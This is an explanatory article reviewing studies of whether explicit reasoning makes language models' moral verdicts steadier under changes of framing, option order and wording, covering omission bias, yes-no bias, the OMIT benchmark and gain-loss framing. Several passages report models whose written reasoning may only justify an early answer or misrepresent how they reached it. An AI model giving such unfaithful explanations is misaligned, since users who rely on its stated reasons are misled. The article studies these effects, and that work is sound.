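# Does explicit reasoning make language models' moral verdicts less sensitive to framing, wording and option order?

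## Moral verdicts, irrelevant changes of presentation, and what counts as explicit reasoning

People regularly ask large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, moral questions such as whether to report a colleague or quit a job. Companies also use these models to screen content and grade the output of other models, often with a simple yes or no. The answers can change when the same case is presented differently. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and one might expect this to make their moral judgments depend less on wording. Researchers have begun to test whether it does.

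Suppose a person is on an important call when their roommate has a serious problem. They could ask whether to leave the call and help, or whether to stay on the call rather than help. These are the only two options, so answering no to one question amounts to answering yes to the other. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, a news report on research at University College London, uses this pair of questions to illustrate language models' tendency to answer no to both. A user who asked the first question would be told to stay on the call, and a user who asked the second would be told to go and help, even though the situation is the same.

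### Verdicts, flips and noise

A moral verdict is the answer a model commits to when asked whether an act is right, permissible or should be done. Answers that pick out the same course of action count as the same verdict, so "no" to leaving and "yes" to staying are one verdict. A presentation effect is a change of verdict caused by a change in how the question is put that gives no moral reason to answer differently. For example, Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' choices shifted when the two options were labelled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". Invariance means giving the same verdict across all morally irrelevant changes in presentation.

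People can disagree about which changes to a moral question should not affect the verdict. Relabelling the options is clearly one, but other changes are open to dispute. For example, people accept one death to save several more readily when the agent diverts a runaway trolley than when he has to push a man onto the tracks himself. *A moral Turing test*, which compared the answers of two GPT-3.5 models with those of 30 people, treats this difference as a framing effect. But someone who thinks that pushing a man to his death is worse than pulling a lever has a reason to answer the two stories differently. For that person, they are different cases, not two presentations of the same case.

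A test of invariance compares a model's answers with one another, so it can be run without knowing which moral verdict is correct. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, gave a model the same story twice, asking once whether it approved of the act and once whether it opposed it, and required a yes or no each time. A model that says yes to the first question should say no to the second. Huang acknowledges, however, that a respondent may neither approve nor oppose, and that a forced yes or no cannot fully separate this neutrality from inconsistency.

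Reversing the order of the options also tests a model's consistency without assuming which moral principle matters most. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) gave five models pairs of short stories, each describing a breach of a different moral principle, and asked which breach was worse. They presented every pair in both orders, at six levels of severity, and tried to derive a ranking of the principles from the choices. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity level, reversing the order changed the ranking or changed where the choices failed to form one.

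Passing such tests proves less than failing them, because a model that approved of taking bribes under every phrasing and in every order would be perfectly invariant. Wasson and colleagues similarly point out that choices that fit a ranking may still come from a process with no moral content, so a consistent ranking is necessary for moral competence but does not establish it. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues that people's biases and rules of thumb serve them well in many circumstances, so anyone who removes a bias from a model has to decide which biases, if any, it should keep. Invariance can also depend on which questions are asked. Huang found that a model's answers to the two members of an approve/oppose pair agreed when it leaned firmly towards one course, and disagreed when its own ratings of the two courses were nearly equal. A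 test made up of easy dilemmas will therefore make almost any model look consistent.

The usual measure of a presentation effect is the flip rate, the share of cases in which the verdict changes when the presentation changes. Taken alone, it misleads, because models choose their words partly at random and can return different verdicts on the same prompt. The flip rate between repeated runs of an identical prompt is called the noise floor, and it can be high. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, a study of trolley questions, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, asked 1,000 times for advice on whether to pull the lever, answered yes 41.5 percent of the time and no 30.7 percent, and otherwise evaded or declined the question. If those requests are counted as repeats of a single prompt, two runs that both give a clear answer will disagree about 49 percent of the time. An experimenter who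 asked once in each option order would therefore see the verdict flip in about half of such trials even if order had no influence.

A little algebra shows how to take the noise out. Suppose a model endorses a given course with probability $p_1$ under one presentation and $p_2$ under another. One run under each gives different verdicts with probability $p_1(1-p_2)+p_2(1-p_1)$. Two runs under the same presentation differ with probability $2p_1(1-p_1)$ in one case and $2p_2(1-p_2)$ in the other. Subtracting the average of these two noise floors from the flip rate leaves

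$$p_1(1-p_2)+p_2(1-p_1)-\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]=(p_1-p_2)^2.$$

If a model gives the same verdict with probability 0.9 under one presentation and 0.6 under another, the raw flip rate is 42 percent, of which noise accounts for 33 points and presentation for 9. Those 9 points understate the effect of presentation, which changed the probability by 30 points. Sampling each presentation many times and comparing the probabilities is safer than counting flips between single answers.

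On familiar dilemmas, the form of a question seems to affect models' answers more than random variation between runs does. Huang tested ten models in 23 configurations with different reasoning settings, asking them to rate courses of action on numerical scales in response to logically equivalent questions. Variation between repeated runs accounted for a median of 9.8 percent of the variance between the forms, and for no more than 27.9 percent in any configuration.

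### Omission bias and the pull of "no"

In June 2025, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025), which compared language models with people in four experiments. The models were GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o from OpenAI, Claude 3.5 from Anthropic and Llama 3.1-Instruct from Meta, according to the psychology writer Dolan (2025) in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*. The researchers asked the models either to advise a person facing a decision or to answer as that person would.

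In the first experiment, the models and a representative sample of 285 Americans answered 22 questions. Nine were collective action problems, in which self-interest conflicts with the good of the group, such as whether to save water in a drought. The other thirteen were moral dilemmas in which breaking a moral rule would bring about the better outcome overall, on subjects such as medically assisted suicide and whistleblowing. Many of the dilemmas are based on historical events. Huang, who reused the story texts word for word, lists a lifeboat, a tyrannicide and a case from Rwanda among them. Six of the thirteen also exist in an omission version.

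The models were more altruistic than people in the collective action problems. In the moral dilemmas they leaned towards doing nothing, more strongly than people did, whether or not acting broke a moral rule. Psychologists call this omission bias. Strictly, it means recommending inaction in both versions of a dilemma even though inaction leads to opposite outcomes in the two. 404 Media's figure for its size comes from questions about helping others, such as whether to keep a job you hate that benefits many people. People chose the altruistic option about half the time whether or not it required them to act. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25 percent of the time on average when it only meant carrying on as before. So the models' altruism depended heavily on which option counted as doing nothing. Some moral traditions hold that causing harm is worse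 than allowing it, and benchmarks that switch the default within one dilemma address that complication.

A bias towards inaction is easy to confuse with a bias towards the word "no", because questions usually ask whether to do something, and answering "no" also favours inaction. The second experiment, which had 474 participants and a preregistered plan, separated the two by rewording the questions. For example, a model could be asked whether to leave a meeting and then whether to stay in it. A model biased only towards inaction would say no and then yes, giving the same verdict twice. A model biased towards "no" would say no both times, contradicting itself, so its answers wouldn't show how far it favours either course independently of the question format. Cheung and colleagues found both biases. Most of the models leaned towards "no", and their advice flipped with the wording.

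The third experiment, also preregistered, had 491 participants and switched to everyday conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers asked each question in two forms, one about doing the thing and one about not doing it. According to 404 Media, people's answers differed by 4.6 percentage points on average between the two forms, and the four models' answers by 9.8 to 33.7 percent. The least sensitive model was therefore about twice as sensitive as the human sample, and the most sensitive about seven times.

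Cheung and colleagues also proposed that the biases come from fine-tuning a model to be a chatbot. In their fourth experiment they compared three versions of Llama 3.1: the pretrained model, which has learned only to continue text; Meta's chatbot version; and Centaur, which other researchers fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. The chatbot version showed strong omission and yes–no biases, and the other two did not. Since Centaur had also been fine-tuned, fine-tuning in itself cannot be the cause. Maier told Dolan that the developers' efforts to make the model behave as a good chatbot had induced the biases. In the published abstract, the team wrote only that the biases "likely" arise from this tuning. That caution is justified, because the experiment covered a single family of models and could not separate the effects of the many choices involved in tuning a chatbot.

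Researchers still disagree about whether presentation in general affects models more than people. Huang describes the yes–no bias as far beyond human sensitivity to framing, but relies for this on Cheung and colleagues and adds no new human sample. Wasson and colleagues point out that people show reversals much like those of their five models when an experimenter changes the order or framing of a moral choice. *A moral Turing test* found that GPT-3.5 reproduced the human difference between the trolley and footbridge cases. Part of the disagreement may come from grouping together different kinds of change. People's answers hardly changed when a question swapped yes for no, but that does not show they would be equally steady when the options are reordered. All four models in the 2025 study predate the general spread of built-in reasoning, so its figures describe how models answer when they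 do not reason at length first.

### Asking for reasoning and getting it

"Explicit reasoning" can refer to three things. Chain-of-thought prompting means instructing a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. It works on ordinary models without retraining. A reasoning-trained model has been trained, mostly by reinforcement learning (rewarding outputs that reach good results), to produce long reasoning before it answers. A thinking mode is a provider's setting that turns such reasoning on or off in the same model, or controls how much of it the model produces.

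These differences limit what an experiment can show. An instruction to think step by step changes the wording of the prompt, which is itself a change of presentation, so a shift in verdicts may come from the extra words rather than the reasoning. Comparing an ordinary model with a reasoning-trained one is even riskier, because the two differ in much besides reasoning. In the trolley study with GPT-4o, OpenAI's reasoning-trained o1-mini answered yes to pulling the lever in 99.2 percent of 1,000 requests, against 41.5 percent for GPT-4o, and yes to pushing the man in 40.1 percent, against none for GPT-4o. These rates measure each model's stance, not whether it would keep its verdict under another wording. Switching thinking on and off within one model comes closest to a controlled experiment.

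Even then, the reasoning setting may not match how much a model reasons. Huang recorded both the amount of reasoning the user requested and the realized reasoning, which is the number of reasoning tokens (words or pieces of words) the model used. The two often differed across more than a million calls on the dilemmas from Cheung and colleagues' study.

| Model and requested setting | Median reasoning tokens per call | Calls with no reasoning at all |
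|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, budget of 8,000 tokens | 639 | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, budget of 8,000 tokens | 476 | 9.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, budget of 8,000 tokens, low effort | 7 | 3.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low effort | 0 | 96.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, maximum effort | 656 | 12.1% |
| GPT-5.5, high effort | 161 | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, low effort | 0 | 60.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, high effort | 65 | 31.6% |

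With a budget of 8,000 tokens, one model produced several hundred tokens of reasoning and another produced seven. The amount also varied with the format of the question. On the plain approve/oppose questions, GPT-5.6 Luna, set to high effort, skipped reasoning in 62.4 percent of calls. Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly did not reason at low effort, so finding no difference between "thinking off" and "low effort" would not show what reasoning does. Sorting the calls afterwards by how much reasoning they contain does not solve the problem, because the model sets the amount call by call and may reason more on the dilemmas where its verdict is least settled.

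The point at which a researcher measures the answer also matters. Wasson and colleagues took each model's choice from the probabilities of the first token it would produce, which gives exact probabilities without repeated sampling. Because no reasoning can occur before the first token, they ran all five models without reasoning, and their finding about order applies only to answers given that way.

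### Why reasoning ought to help

The case for expecting steadier verdicts from a model that reasons comes down to three premises.

The first assumption is that the model has, in some usable form, a judgment about a case, such as whether one should leave a meeting to help a roommate. This judgment does not depend on presentation, and the wording of the question only interferes with its expression. But there may be no such judgment. As Wasson and colleagues observe, nothing in the objective of predicting the next token requires a model to weigh the values at stake, and a model could produce a new verdict each time from whatever cues the prompt contains.

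Second, reasoning would have to reach that judgment however the question is presented. A model asked whether to stay in the meeting would have to work out that staying means leaving the roommate without help, and so weigh the same considerations as if it had been asked whether to leave the meeting. But reasoning starts from the user's wording. If the first lines restate the question in the user's terms, the rest of the reasoning may develop the side those terms favour, and a longer chain would then only increase the wording's influence.

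Third, the model reports the conclusion its written steps support. But the wording may have already fixed the answer, with the steps written to justify it. Even a model that reasons soundly to "go and help" still has to express that conclusion as a yes, a no or a letter, and a bias towards one of those symbols can return at that point.

If all three premises hold, reasoning should reduce presentation effects to the noise floor. If a model that demonstrably reasoned still changes its verdicts with presentation by more than that, at least one premise is false, though the result does not show which. Steady verdicts are also ambiguous, because a model whose reasoning always ended in "do nothing" would pass every test of wording and option order without judging the particular case.

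## Acting and not acting when the default is switched

To detect a model that always advises doing nothing, researchers have to change what doing nothing leads to. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) does this with OMIT, a benchmark of 218 moral dilemmas, each in two versions that offer the same two outcomes but swap which one happens by default.

In one of them, a driver has hit and badly injured a deer, and a friend in the car knows how to kill it humanely. In what Lee and colleagues call the action frame, the friend waits for the driver's word, and the model has to say whether it would have the friend kill the deer. In the omission frame, the friend will kill the deer unless the driver intervenes, and the model has to say whether it would stop the friend. Both frames have the same two possible outcomes, in which the deer either dies quickly or goes on suffering.

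In both frames, "no" means the driver does not step in. But "no" leaves the deer suffering in the action frame and lets it die in the omission frame. A model that bases its answer on the outcome should therefore give opposite answers to the two questions.

| Have the friend kill the deer? | Stop the friend from killing it? | What happens to the deer | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Dies in both frames | Consistent |
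| No | Yes | Suffers in both frames | Consistent |
| No | No | Suffers in the action frame, dies in the omission frame | Omission bias |
| Yes | Yes | Dies in the action frame, suffers in the omission frame | Action bias |

Lee and colleagues count how often a model produces each pattern. If $n$ is the number of dilemmas for which both answers are readable, and $n_{NN}$ is the number with two noes, and so on, then

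$$\text{omission-bias rate}=\frac{n_{NN}}{n},\qquad \text{action-bias rate}=\frac{n_{YY}}{n},\qquad \text{consistent rate}=\frac{n_{YN}+n_{NY}}{n}.$$

The rates of omission bias, action bias and consistency sum to one, so if omission bias falls, at least one of the other two must rise.

### The dilemmas and the models' direct answers

Lee and colleagues started from 680 ambiguous scenarios in MoralChoice, a 2023 collection of moral dilemmas. OpenAI's GPT-5 rewrote them as pairs, of which 657 were usable. A smaller model, GPT-4.1 mini, then answered each pair in five roles: a utilitarian, who wants the greatest total well-being; a Kantian, who asks whether everyone could follow the same rule; a virtue ethicist, who asks what a person of good character would do; a care ethicist, who looks to relationships and dependence; and a contractualist, who looks for a choice that nobody could reasonably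 reject. The team kept the 218 dilemmas on which at least one role consistently favoured one outcome and at least one other consistently favoured the opposite.

This procedure picks out dilemmas that provoke omission bias. Across the eight models in the main test, the average omission-bias rate was about 30 percent on the selected dilemmas and about 17 percent on random draws from all 657. Lee and colleagues take the difference as evidence that their selection works, and found that picking the longest scenarios, or those with the most kinds of harm, raised the rate much less. But the 30 percent figure describes contested dilemmas and would overstate how often the same models show the bias on a broader mix. Comparisons between prompts are safer because every prompt ran on the same 218 dilemmas.

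In the baseline, each model saw one frame at a time and had to answer yes or no without giving reasons. Omission bias ranged from 6.3 percent for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55.0 percent for Gemma 3 12B, one of Google's small open models. In each of three model families, the larger model had the lower rate. The gap was widest in Meta's Llama 3.1, where the rate was 49.1 percent for the 8-billion-parameter version and 11.0 percent for the 70-billion-parameter version.

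Gemini showed less omission bias than Llama 3.1 70B, but its verdicts were less consistent when the default was switched. It was consistent in 71.0 percent of dilemmas, compared with 84.4 percent for Llama, so its verdict depended on the default nearly twice as often. In most of the inconsistent cases, Gemini answered yes both times, choosing to intervene whatever the default. This happened in 22.7 percent of all dilemmas, the highest action-bias rate of the eight models.

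Consistency rates also need to be compared with chance. A model that answered "yes" or "no" at random with equal probability would be consistent half the time. Llama 3.1 8B was consistent in 45.9 percent of dilemmas, and its rates imply that it answered "no" to about 72 percent of all questions. A model that answered "no" at random 72 percent of the time in both frames would be consistent in about 40 percent of dilemmas. Much of Llama's behavior on OMIT is therefore hard to distinguish from a habit of answering "no". Lee and colleagues report no repeated runs of identical prompts, so the amount of random variation is unknown, and it may account for some of the double noes and double yeses in every model.

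A further weakness of OMIT is that inaction always goes with the word "no", so the benchmark, unlike Cheung and colleagues' reworded questions, cannot separate omission bias from a bias towards "no". Results for GPT-4o suggest that the word matters. In *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, the preprint of their study, Cheung and colleagues named GPT-4o as the exception to the models' tendency to answer "no". When Lee and colleagues ran five more models without any reasoning prompt, GPT-4o had an omission-bias rate of 6.0 percent, the lowest of all thirteen. This is a single model, so it proves little. Adding questions such as "Will you let your friend go ahead?", where "yes" means inaction, would separate the two biases.

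The omission-bias rates of the other four additional models were 11.9 percent for xAI's Grok 4.3, 17.9 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 22.0 percent for DeepSeek Chat and 25.2 percent for Zhipu's GLM-4.6. Newer models thus still show omission bias on these dilemmas, though less often than the small open models.

Doing nothing in OMIT also always means letting events take their expected course. *CogBias* (2026), a study of cognitive biases in language models, groups omission bias with status quo bias, a preference for the current state of things, but notes that the psychologists Ritov and Baron separated the two experimentally in 1992. A dilemma in which keeping things as they are requires action would separate them for models too.

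### Four prompts that ask for reasoning

Lee and colleagues then tried four prompts on the eight models, applying each separately to the two frames.

The step-by-step prompt is ordinary chain-of-thought prompting. The counter-argument prompt asks the model for a tentative yes or no, then one sentence making the strongest case for the opposite answer, then a final answer. The mirrored-case prompt asks for a tentative answer and a sentence of reasoning. The model then imagines the same situation with the default reversed, judges that version afresh, and answers the original question. The principle-first prompt tells the model to first ignore the question and state its general moral position on the situation in one sentence, without using "yes", "no" or any action verb from the question. The model then applies that principle to answer the question.

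The table gives the omission-bias rate and, after the slash, the consistent rate, both in percent. What remains up to 100 is action bias.

| Model | Direct answer | Step by step | Counter-argument | Mirrored case | Principle first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3 / 71.0 | 4.4 / 77.9 | 15.8 / 69.4 | 68.3 / 30.7 | 8.3 / 74.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0 / 44.0 | 9.6 / 67.0 | 81.2 / 18.8 | 73.9 / 25.2 | 33.0 / 62.8 |
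| Gemma 3 27B | 29.8 / 65.6 | 3.7 / 72.9 | 39.4 / 59.2 | 55.0 / 45.0 | 5.5 / 76.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.0 / 52.8 | 27.1 / 66.4 | 39.4 / 58.3 | 58.7 / 39.9 | 19.7 / 74.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1 / 45.9 | 38.1 / 54.1 | 43.3 / 40.5 | 96.3 / 3.7 | 89.6 / 10.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0 / 84.4 | 8.7 / 74.8 | 14.7 / 78.4 | 35.8 / 63.3 | 1.4 / 79.2 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 27.4 / 64.2 | 13.0 / 75.8 | 64.7 / 35.3 | 45.9 / 50.5 | 6.0 / 78.0 |
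| Qwen3.5 27B | 16.5 / 82.1 | 7.4 / 84.8 | 24.8 / 74.8 | 19.7 / 77.5 | 2.3 / 89.4 |
| Mean | 30.0 / 63.7 | 14.0 / 71.7 | 40.4 / 54.3 | 56.7 / 42.0 | 20.7 / 68.2 |

Thinking step by step lowered omission bias in all eight models and more than halved the mean, which fell by 16 points. Consistent answers rose by only 8 points, because mean action bias (intervening in both frames) rose from 6.2 to 14.3 percent. In Gemma 3 12B, action bias rose from 0.9 to 23.4 percent. Llama 3.1 70B, initially the most consistent model, gave almost 10 points fewer consistent answers while its omission bias hardly changed, so reasoning must have led it to intervene in both frames on some pairs it had answered consistently.

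The principle-first prompt has a slightly weaker average because of one model, Llama 3.1 8B, whose omission bias rose from 49.1 to 89.6 percent when it had to state a principle first. Over the other seven models, the mean consistent rate was 76.4 percent with the principle-first prompt, 74.2 percent with step-by-step reasoning and 66.3 percent with direct answers. Gemini's omission bias also rose by two points under the principle-first prompt, but its consistency improved a little. Both Llama models became less consistent.

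The prompt asking for a mirrored case increased omission bias and reduced consistency in every model, and Llama 3.1 8B answered no both times in 96.3 percent of dilemmas. These results are surprising because the prompt describes exactly the comparison that the benchmark makes. The counter-argument prompt increased omission bias in six models and reduced it in GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B, but only GPT-4o mini became more consistent.

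Lee and colleagues tested statistically whether each prompt reduced omission bias. The test counts a switch from answering no twice to answering yes twice as a success, although the model's verdict still depends on the default. The researchers acknowledge this and recommend reading the three rates together. By those rates, writing out reasons before answering made most of these models moderately more consistent, and no prompt raised any model's consistent rate by more than 23 points. Without any reasoning prompt, the larger Llama's consistent rate was 38 points higher than the smaller one's.

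### Built-in thinking

None of this is a test of reasoning-trained models. Lee and colleagues do not report a thinking setting for the models they tested, and they compare different prompts, not the same model with thinking on and off.

The results for the two Qwen3.5 models are harder to interpret. According to Qwen, the Alibaba team that develops them, these models think before they respond unless the user turns thinking off in a setting. The baseline instructions allow only a line with "yes" or "no", but this limits the visible answer and may not affect the thinking before it. If Lee and colleagues left the default in place, Qwen's "direct" answers already involved reasoning, and the step-by-step prompt only added more. The 82.1 percent consistent rate of Qwen3.5 27B would then describe a model that had thought first. The comparison between prompts is cleaner for the other six models,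 and most of them show a difference in the same direction.

### Does an early answer cause the trouble?

The step-by-step and principle-first prompts let the model write about the case before it answers yes or no, whereas the two harmful prompts require a tentative answer first. Lee and colleagues base their explanation on this difference. They suggest that when a dilemma is hard, a model leans towards inaction too soon, and any reasoning after an early "no" may only justify it. If the model first settles on a principle, such as that one should end pointless suffering, the same principle leads to "yes" in one frame and "no" in the other.

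They illustrate this with Llama 3.1 70B's answers about a doctor whose colleague is illegally giving vital medicine to poor patients for free. Answering directly, the model would neither file a report nor withdraw one already on its way, so the patients would keep their medicine in the first frame and lose it in the second. Thinking step by step, it weighed the benefit to the patients against the law in both frames. It decided not to file a report in the first and to withdraw the report in the second, so the patients would keep their medicine in both.

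Other research makes the first half of the explanation plausible. *DERELAB* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning with rules that have exceptions, measured whether models update correctly when new information goes against an earlier answer. The odds that GPT-5.1 would update correctly were nearly 900 times higher when the update fitted its earlier answer than when it went against it. The gap between these two cases was 0.670 for Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and only 0.008 for its thinking variant. The tasks are not moral ones, but the results suggest that an early answer can keep a model from updating correctly and that built-in thinking can reduce this effect.

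Still, this explanation does not fit all of Lee and colleagues' results. If the tentative answers resembled the direct answers and the model merely defended them, omission bias would stay near 30 percent. It rose to 40.4 percent with the counter-argument prompt and to 56.7 percent with the mirrored case, matched mostly by a drop in consistent pairs. So either the instructions made the first answers more cautious, or the models changed their answers afterwards, more often from "yes" to "no" than the reverse. One possible reason is that a model that has just argued both sides falls back on "no" as the safe choice. The bias would then come from unresolved doubt and have little to do with sticking to an early answer. Comparing the tentative and final answers, which are both in the transcripts, would distinguish the two explanations.

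The evidence for the second half, that a principle carries over, is also mixed. Lee and colleagues looked at 517 cases in which a model had given two noes when answering directly, and searched the step-by-step reasoning for moral principles, duties or named ethical theories. After reasoning, 270 of the cases became consistent, 174 remained double noes and 73 became double yeses. Principle-like language appeared in 60.7 percent of the cases that became consistent, 44.8 percent of those that stayed the same and 61.6 percent of the double yeses. It was therefore associated with moving away from inaction, but it did not predict whether the model became consistent or switched to intervening every time.

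The 174 unchanged cases do not prove rationalization either, although researchers often treat an answer that is the same with and without reasoning as a sign that the reasoning came after the fact. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that unchanged answers occur mostly on questions where the model already holds a strong belief, and that reasoning more often misrepresents how the model reached its answer when the belief is weak. An unchanged double no may come from a model that leans firmly towards inaction.

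The four prompts also differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of order. The principle-first prompt changes the order, forbids the question's words and makes the model name a norm. The cleanest test would keep every instruction the same and only move the statement of principle from before the answer to after it. Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, ran a similar test on 640 versions of a dilemma about a self-driving car whose brakes fail. Models that reasoned before choosing whom to save mostly appealed to duties and rules, while models that chose first and explained afterwards appealed more to outcomes. Order therefore affects which reasons a model gives. The study did not switch defaults, and its list of duty-based reasons includes things like equal treatment, the law and protecting the vulnerable,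 but no rule against causing harm oneself. It leaves open whether order changes omission bias.

Another test would present the model's tentative answer as another model's. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) reports that models hold on to a first answer when they see it as their own. Models told that the first answer came from another model changed their minds about as often when they could see it (33.2 percent) as when they could not (31.3 percent). If commitment to an early answer drives omission bias, attributing the answer to another model should bring the rate of omission bias back down.

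It would also help to know at what point in its reasoning a model settles on a verdict. *Think Before You Lie* (2026), which studies honesty, interrupted models' reasoning at the end of each sentence and forced an answer there. It also counted how often the instruction to reason flipped the answer before any reasoning had taken place. Both measurements would be useful on OMIT, where the extra instructions might by themselves account for some of the change in verdicts. One of the models in that study, Gemma 3 27B, is also among the eight models.

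Finally, the benchmark doesn't control for the amount of text. Before models acted, *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) had them either think about what was morally at stake or do an equally long task unrelated to morality. In both models whose actions departed from their own moral judgment, moral deliberation brought the action closer to that judgment than the unrelated task did. In one of them, OLMo-3, naming the relevant norm accounted for about a third of the effect, with wide uncertainty. This supports Lee and colleagues' view that the content of the reasoning matters. It also suggests that stating a principle may be only part of what helps.

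### Is omission bias a mistake?

The name presupposes that a model has made a mistake when it answers no under both frames. On a consequentialist view, which judges acts by their results, it has, because both frames offer the same results and the model picks a different one each time. But many people hold that doing harm is worse than allowing it, and for them switching the default changes the choice itself, not just its presentation.

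Such a person can defend answering "no" both times in the deer case. Ordering the deer's death makes the driver responsible for a killing, and stopping the friend makes the driver responsible for its further suffering. If neither outcome is clearly better, refusing to bring about either one is coherent. In the omission frame, the driver may also hesitate to overrule a friend who has a view of the matter. Lee and colleagues barred superiors from the friend's role because a model might answer "no" out of obedience, but they kept friends, spouses and colleagues.

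The defence covers only close calls, since even people who give weight to the distinction between doing and allowing rarely think it outweighs every difference in results. Lee and colleagues mention a model that would let a scheduled operation go ahead but would not arrange the same operation if nobody had scheduled it. If the operation is clearly good for the patient, the distinction doesn't explain why one should fail to arrange it. The defence is also weaker when the agent set up the default. In an example from the rewriting instructions, someone owes an old debt to a relative and has either not started repaying it or has scheduled a transfer for the next morning. Letting one's own transfer go through is hardly an omission, so the distinction doesn't excuse a model that will neither start the payment nor cancel it.

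The distinction between acting and refraining does not justify answering yes to both questions. Someone who thinks acting needs a stronger justification than refraining has no reason to act both times, and neither does a consequentialist. Two yeses would make sense if the questions were about what is permissible, because one may be allowed both to do something and to prevent it, but OMIT's questions are about what the agent will do. So when step-by-step reasoning turns double noes into double yeses, it replaces a pattern that some moral views can justify with one that is harder to justify on any of them.

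Lee and colleagues do not claim that either acting or refraining is morally better. A questionnaire from psychology could distinguish a moral rule from a plain preference for inaction, because it estimates separately how much a respondent cares about consequences, how strictly they follow moral norms and how much they prefer inaction as such. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) gave it to six models, including two reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3. But the study compared models that answered alone with models that had discussed the dilemma in a group, so it does not isolate the effect of reasoning.

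Even without that instrument, the results make it hard to believe that most of these models have a conviction about doing and allowing. Someone with that conviction would say no twice to roughly the same dilemmas however they were asked to think about them. Gemini 2.0 Flash said no twice in 6.3 percent of dilemmas when it answered directly, 4.4 percent after thinking step by step and 68.3 percent after imagining the mirrored case.

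## Lives saved and lives lost

Switching the default changes who has to act, but the best-known test of framing changes only the words that describe the acts and their outcomes. In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes for fighting it. Some read how many lives each programme would save, and others read how many people would die under each.

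| | Described by lives saved | Described by deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Sure programme | 200 people will be saved | 400 people will die |
| Gamble | 1/3 probability that 600 will be saved, 2/3 that no one will | 1/3 probability that nobody will die, 2/3 that 600 will |

Anyone whom a programme fails to save will die, so the deaths always equal 600 minus the lives saved. The sure programme saves 200 and therefore loses 400. The gamble loses nobody if it saves all 600, and loses 600 if it saves nobody, with the same probabilities in both columns. The two programmes also come out level on average:

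$$\tfrac13\times600+\tfrac23\times0=200\ \text{saved},\qquad \tfrac13\times0+\tfrac23\times600=400\ \text{dead}.$$

Someone who cares only about the expected number of survivors has no reason to prefer either programme, and someone who dislikes gambling with lives can reasonably take the sure one. Their preference should be the same whether the outcomes are described as lives saved or as deaths. But 72 percent of Tversky and Kahneman's participants chose the sure programme when they read about lives saved, and 22 percent did when they read about deaths. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of survey answers from over 2,000 people, includes a replication in which participants rated their preference from 1 (strongly favouring the sure programme) to 6 (strongly favouring the gamble). The average answer was 2.85 for lives saved and 3.84 for deaths.

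Tversky and Kahneman showed each person only one version of the problem, so no one could give contradictory answers. A model can answer both versions in separate conversations, so any reversal comes from the same respondent.

### Does "200 will be saved" mean exactly 200?

The charge of inconsistency assumes that people read the numbers as exact. But "200 people will be saved" leaves open what happens to the other 400, and a reader may take it to mean that at least 200 will survive. Payne (2025) notes in *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* that the psychologist David Mandel found the framing effect largely disappears when one accounts for how people interpret such numbers.

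Let $s$ be the number of people the sure programme saves. If the numbers are read as exact, $s=200$ in both versions. If they are read as "at least", "200 will be saved" means $s\ge200$, while "400 will die" means at least 400 deaths, so $s\le200$. The gamble saves 200 on average under either reading, because its outcomes are all or nothing. Under the "at least" reading, someone who wants as many survivors as possible should therefore take the sure programme in the first version and the gamble in the second, as most people do. Switching is not a mistake on this reading, because the two versions give different information about the sure programme.

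A model's change of verdict could be defended in the same way, if the model reads each number as "at least" that many. Putting "exactly" before each number would test this, because it rules out that reading and still leaves two different wordings to compare.

### Models that answer directly

Talboy and Fuller (2023), in *Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence*, gave a version of the problem to ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard. All three picked one programme when the outcomes were described as lives saved and the other when they were described as deaths, and gave long but incorrect explanations for their choices. Bard answered consistently when retested in August 2023. The study used one disease item and reported one choice per wording, so the switches could be due to chance rather than framing.

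Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) ran a much larger test in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*. They wrote four scenarios like the disease problem, with 600 people, a $600,000 reserve fund, 600 units of city equipment or 600 hectares of forest at risk. Each scenario had a gain wording and a loss wording, and each model answered 120 times per wording with a single letter. None of the models reasoned first, and the researchers switched off Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking. In another condition, the models could read up to four cards with more details about the options before choosing.

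| Model | Chose sure option, gain wording | Chose sure option, loss wording | Gap in points | Gap after four cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 38% | 62 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 59% | 41 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% | 28% | 69 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 70% | 27 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 5% | 79 | 32 |
| GPT-4o mini | 83% | 23% | 60 | 66 |

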